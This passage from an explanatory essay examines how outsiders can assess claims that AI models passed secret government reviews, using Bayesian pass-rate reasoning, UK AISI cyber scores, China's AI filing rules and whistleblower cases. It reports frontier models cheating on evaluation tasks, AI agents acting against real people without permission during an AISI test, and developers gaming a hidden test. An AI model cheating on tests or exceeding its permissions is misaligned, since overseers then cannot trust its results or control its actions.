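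Mathematics also can't settle whether a rule is adequate. Kroll and colleagues point out that software proved correct does what its specification requires, but the specification may still be bad policy. An agency could prove that its secret threshold was below 70, that the threshold hadn't changed in two years, and that it had applied the threshold to every model. Someone would still have to decide whether a model that scores 69 is safe to release, and for that they would need to know what the score measures.

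Bamberger and colleagues note that committing to a rule in advance prevents tampering but also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. An agency can replace a bad threshold by publishing a new commitment, but it will have to explain the change without revealing what it changed.

They also worry that easy proofs could encourage too much secrecy, because officials who can prove a fact about a document may stop asking whether they could release it. A zero-knowledge proof might be the best available evidence about a classified hacking test, but publishing the White House framework would be simpler and would tell outsiders far more.

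## What can outsiders find out with no access to the criteria or the reviewers?

Outsiders often have only an announcement that something passed, without cryptographic proof or a report from a cleared overseer. They can still estimate how far to trust the announcement, test the product themselves, and look for patterns in what officials approve, delay or refuse. They usually learn more about the product this way than about the secret standard.

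### What a pass is worth

Suppose the warehouse owner thinks that 80% of the padlocks on the market are safe. If the government's test is strict, 95% of safe locks pass it and so do 10% of unsafe ones. If it is lax, the figures are 99% and 90%. The chance that a lock is safe, given that it passed the strict test, is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.76}{0.78} \approx 97\%.$$

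For the lax test, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.792}{0.972} \approx 81\%,$$

so a pass tells the owner almost nothing he didn't already believe. If he thinks the test is equally likely to be strict or lax, the answer is

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.792}{0.78 + 0.972} \approx 89\%.$$

The pass is also slight evidence that the test is lax, because more locks pass a lax test. After seeing one lock pass, he should lower his estimate of the chance that the test is strict from 50% to about 45%.

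A published pass rate would help the owner a lot, since 78% of all locks pass the strict test and 97% pass the lax one. If the agency reported that 16 of 20 locks had passed, that result would be about 110 times as likely under the strict test as under the lax one. The owner could then trust the next lock that passed almost as much as if he knew the test was strict. If all 20 had passed, that result would be about 80 times as likely under the lax test, and he could be only 82% confident in the next lock that passed.

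These figures depend on which locks the makers submit. If they test thoroughly beforehand and 99% of the locks they submit are safe, 94% will pass even the strict test, so a high pass rate doesn't prove the test is lenient.

Outsiders can't work out a pass rate for the US review of AI models because they can't count the models that officials have reviewed, let alone those that worried them. In August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House wouldn't say when companies would start using the framework either (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

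### Testing against a public criterion

An outsider who can't check a verdict can test the product against a public standard. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of diesel cars that had passed the official American laboratory test. Without seeing the cars' software, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, but the limit and the laboratory procedure were public, so regulators could test that explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during it.

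The closest equivalent for frontier AI models is the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested them since November 2023 and publishes some of its results, for example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI isn't a complete outsider, because developers give it early access to some models. But it has no part in the American review, and others outside that review can read its reports.

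AISI tests hacking ability with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the first two is probably too small to matter, since it amounts to less than one task if the four levels contain equal numbers of tasks.

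Scores like these could help outsiders interpret a verdict based on secret criteria. Suppose the NSA announced that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were covered frontier models and that the other two weren't. Outsiders could then estimate that its threshold was equivalent to a score between 52% and 69% on AISI's expert tasks. The estimate would be rough because the NSA may test different skills.

Without such announcements, the scores don't fully explain officials' decisions. GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview, yet it stayed on sale in June, while officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, reportedly because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Perhaps the government's tests measured something that AISI's did not, or perhaps officials didn't restrict GPT-5.5 because customers already had it.

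Outside tests are more useful for open models, which the American review reportedly leaves out. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind the leading models. Outsiders can use such tests to learn how capable an unreviewed model is without knowing the secret threshold.

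AISI's tests have limits. Its simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, lack some of the security a real network would have. The strongest models were starting to exceed what its cyber tests could measure by the time Help Net Security published *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and a test can't distinguish between models once most of them score close to 100%. Raw scores also need checking, because all five models that AISI examined for cheating broke the rules in some tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

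As with the locksmith who opened the Model 7, a poor result counts against the product but doesn't show that officials misapplied their standard.

### Inferring a rule from decisions

Officials who keep a standard secret still have to act on it, and outsiders can often see what they do. If the lock agency approves mechanical locks in two weeks but takes four months on electronic ones, it probably tests the electronics. If it refused the Model 7 until the maker thickened the shackle, it probably tests for cutting. The conditions attached to an approval tend to be the most informative. For instance, a limit of two copies per key suggests that officials worry about duplicates.

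Delays are harder to interpret because reviewers may simply be busy. Suppose they find a serious problem in 20% of products. They take more than 30 days over 60% of those products and over 20% of the rest. The chance that a late product has a serious problem is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 43\%.$$

That is about twice the starting figure, but if a backlog made nearly every review late, outsiders could learn almost nothing from a delay. In the American AI review, outsiders often can't measure a delay because nobody has to announce when the government's 30 days began.

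Outsiders can do much better when they have enough decisions to study. The best example is *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), a field experiment on Chinese social media, where the censors' rules are secret. The researchers opened accounts on 100 sites, submitted 1,200 different posts in 2013 and recorded which ones the censors blocked or removed. Some posts were about protests and similar events, such as a village demonstration over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. Others were about government policies that had caused no protest, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. Within each topic, some posts supported the government and some criticised it.

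The researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random and kept their length, keywords and authors similar, so any large difference in censorship had to come from the topic or the opinion. Posts about events linked to protest were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made almost no difference, even when it named senior officials. Many scholars had believed that the censors mainly aimed to remove criticism.

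The experiment also revealed posts that never appeared online, which passive observation had missed. The largest earlier study followed more than 11 million posts, but it could include only those that had been published. In the experiment, 40% of posts first went into automatic review, and 63% of those never appeared.

King and colleagues then set up their own social media site in China, closed to everyone else, and bought the software that real sites use. The supplier's support staff explained how to satisfy the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Answering such questions was legitimate customer service and safer for the staff than a secret interview. An outsider might similarly learn a lot about a secret lock standard from a consultant who prepares locks for the test.

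But the researchers couldn't recover the exact list of banned keywords, because the data contained far more distinct words than posts. They also had no evidence that anyone had written down the rule about protests, which may have emerged from many separate decisions. They had discovered how the censors behaved, which is often what people most want to know, but they couldn't check whether the censors were following a written rule.

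For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu later asked nine AI models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the models from outside China refused more than 3%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models probably weren't just worse at answering questions.

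The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which may explain its low refusal rate. But it was only one model, and differences in companies' training data and customers could also affect refusal rates. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Even if regulation did cause them, a company unsure of the rules might make its model refuse more than officials require, so outsiders can't infer the official rule directly from the model's behaviour.

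### China's register of AI services

China's rules for AI services are partly public, so outsiders don't have to infer all of them. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot or similar service to the public. It must also follow published technical standards. The most important is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in what a model writes, from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and breach of copyright, and sets numerical pass marks:

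| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

Outsiders can debate these numbers, unlike the NSA's threshold. They might object that a model passes even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk. They can also calculate the effect of chance. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time, just below the pass mark, has about a 17% chance of reaching it on a random sample of 1,000 questions, and over a 40% chance if the company can try three times with fresh samples. Outsiders can also see that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard their own models have to meet.

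The standard gives the subjects and minimum numbers of test questions, but each company writes its own question bank and updates it at least once a month. The company submits a test set to the regulator, which doesn't publish it. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the public sees only an algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its purpose and a filing number.

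Officials also test models themselves, using accounts that companies create for them. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found no official information on what those tests contain, although everyone agreed that political content was central. Those interviews predate the final standard, but Pi and colleagues still describe local regulators holding rounds of consultation and testing that have no explicit legal basis. Regulators may use the published pass marks as a reference or may be stricter. Their own test questions do not appear to be officially public.

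Companies may not know the questions either. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) relays a Financial Times report about a Chinese company whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after "guessing and adjusting". According to Marketing-Interactive, that took months.

Outsiders can't calculate a pass rate because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can adjust its model and try again. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The increase might mean that the tests became easier, more companies applied, or companies became better at passing.

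Customers can use the register to catch a false claim of registration. Services already on the market must display their model's name and filing number, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and anyone can look up the number on the official list. But the public entry doesn't show which version officials tested. By November 2025 DeepSeek had only two entries in the algorithm register, the first from June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous.

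Researchers have also used the register to study the industry. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 entries and concluded that Chinese AI development was a free-for-all rather than a centrally planned race. The result is useful but has little to do with whether the registered models are safe.

In Britain's register of algorithms used by government, public bodies publish detailed descriptions of their tools, but no regulator reviews them. Outsiders therefore have much more to read than in China, but no official decision to interpret.

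### Insiders, accidents and other audiences

Some facts about a test come out only because an insider reports them. In 2014 Tyler Shultz, an employee of the American blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to New York's laboratory regulator under a false name because Theranos had run official quality checks on other manufacturers' machines, not on the ones it had invented and used for some patients. No outsider reading the results could have known which machines had produced them. The following year another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators, whose inspectors then found serious faults in the laboratory.

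A person who reveals a classified test of AI models risks prosecution, although there are legal channels to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. Employees of a developer may be able to report facts that aren't classified, such as a change to the model after the review. One person's account can be mistaken or self-serving, so it is more credible if documents support it or a second insider confirms it.

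Accident reports can reveal how reviewers work. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. Some of the AI agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI also reported that the agents had access to the open internet and that some of their safety filters were off during the test. Those details help outsiders judge AISI's other results, because a model may behave differently with its filters on.

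Public databases of AI incidents are a useful place to start, but an outsider should read the original source before relying on an entry. For example, the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) is a machine-written summary of research that found American models, too, often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders. It carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

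Outsiders can also compare what a claimant tells different audiences. An advertisement may call a lock "government approved", while the contract with a warehouse promises only that the lock is free of manufacturing defects. The contract is usually the better guide because the maker can lose money if it is wrong. Documents for investors are usually a better guide for the same reason. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that, on the day President Trump signed the order on AI, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a sale of shares. In the United States, a company has to make such a filing public before it sells the shares, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about important risks. If Anthropic's prospectus warned that a government review could delay its models and its launch posts never mentioned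 one, outsiders could ask about the difference.

Omissions and deletions are weaker evidence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have asked the companies to keep its findings private. In May the Commerce Department also deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders can detect such deletions from saved copies of web pages, but they can't learn the reason that way.

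### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

The researchers in China could submit 1,200 posts, but leading AI developers release only a few models a year. In June the US government intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were new, closed, strong at hacking and made by large American companies. Any of these features might have mattered to officials, and outsiders can't tell which did from so few cases. Even three passes out of three would be only about twice as likely with the lax lock test as with the strict one.

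More cases don't help if outsiders see an unrepresentative selection. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary review, and one that gets a bad result can choose not to disclose it. In China, some local governments pay for successful registrations. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm, so companies there may register algorithms they otherwise wouldn't.

Outsiders also can't assume that every decision follows the secret standard. Transformer reports that the restrictions on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect. If so, anyone trying to infer a technical threshold from that episode would be looking for a number that officials may not have used.

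Working out an undisclosed standard can help people game it. The company that passed China's test by "guessing and adjusting" used much the same method as a researcher, but to get approval, and each attempt gave it more information about what officials would accept. King and colleagues heard in interviews that even website operators were uncertain about the requirements. They suggest that vagueness may itself be a means of control, because people stay further from a limit when they are unsure where it is.

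Outsiders who work out part of a secret safety test have to decide how much to publish. They could report that the test seems to neglect attacks on power networks without giving the prompts that exploit the gap. They could also tell the agency first and give it time to respond. But if a few researchers can infer the test, a developer with more money and a stronger motive probably can too, and the public should know that the test's results are less reliable than they appear.

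### Questions to put to a claimant

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who evaluates the most powerful models, on what terms, and who learns the results. Outsiders can ask narrower versions of these questions that a claimant can answer without revealing the text of a standard, its threshold, its test items or any reviewer's name. An agency may still have a good reason not to answer one of them. But a claimant that can't say which version of its product passed gives people little reason to rely on the claim.

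- Are you saying that somebody reviewed the product, that it passed, or that it is safe?
- Which version did the reviewers test, and what have you changed since?
- Did the standard have a fixed text before the test began? Has anyone revised it since?
- How many times did you submit the product, and did you alter it between attempts?
- How many products have the reviewers examined under this standard, and how many passed first time?
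- What would have happened if yours had failed?
- Did the approval come with conditions, and does the product on sale meet them?
- Who employs and pays the reviewers, and how soon may they come to work for you?
- Did you help write the standard or see a draft, and did your competitors have the same opportunity?
- Do the officials who approved the product use it themselves for anything important?
- Did you receive a written assessment? (Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), lets US officials share theirs with AI developers "as appropriate".)
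- Are the reviewers free to correct you in public if you overstate what they found?
- Have you described the review in the same way to investors, insurers and large customers?
- May independent researchers test the product and publish the results without your permission?
- What evidence would make you withdraw the claim?
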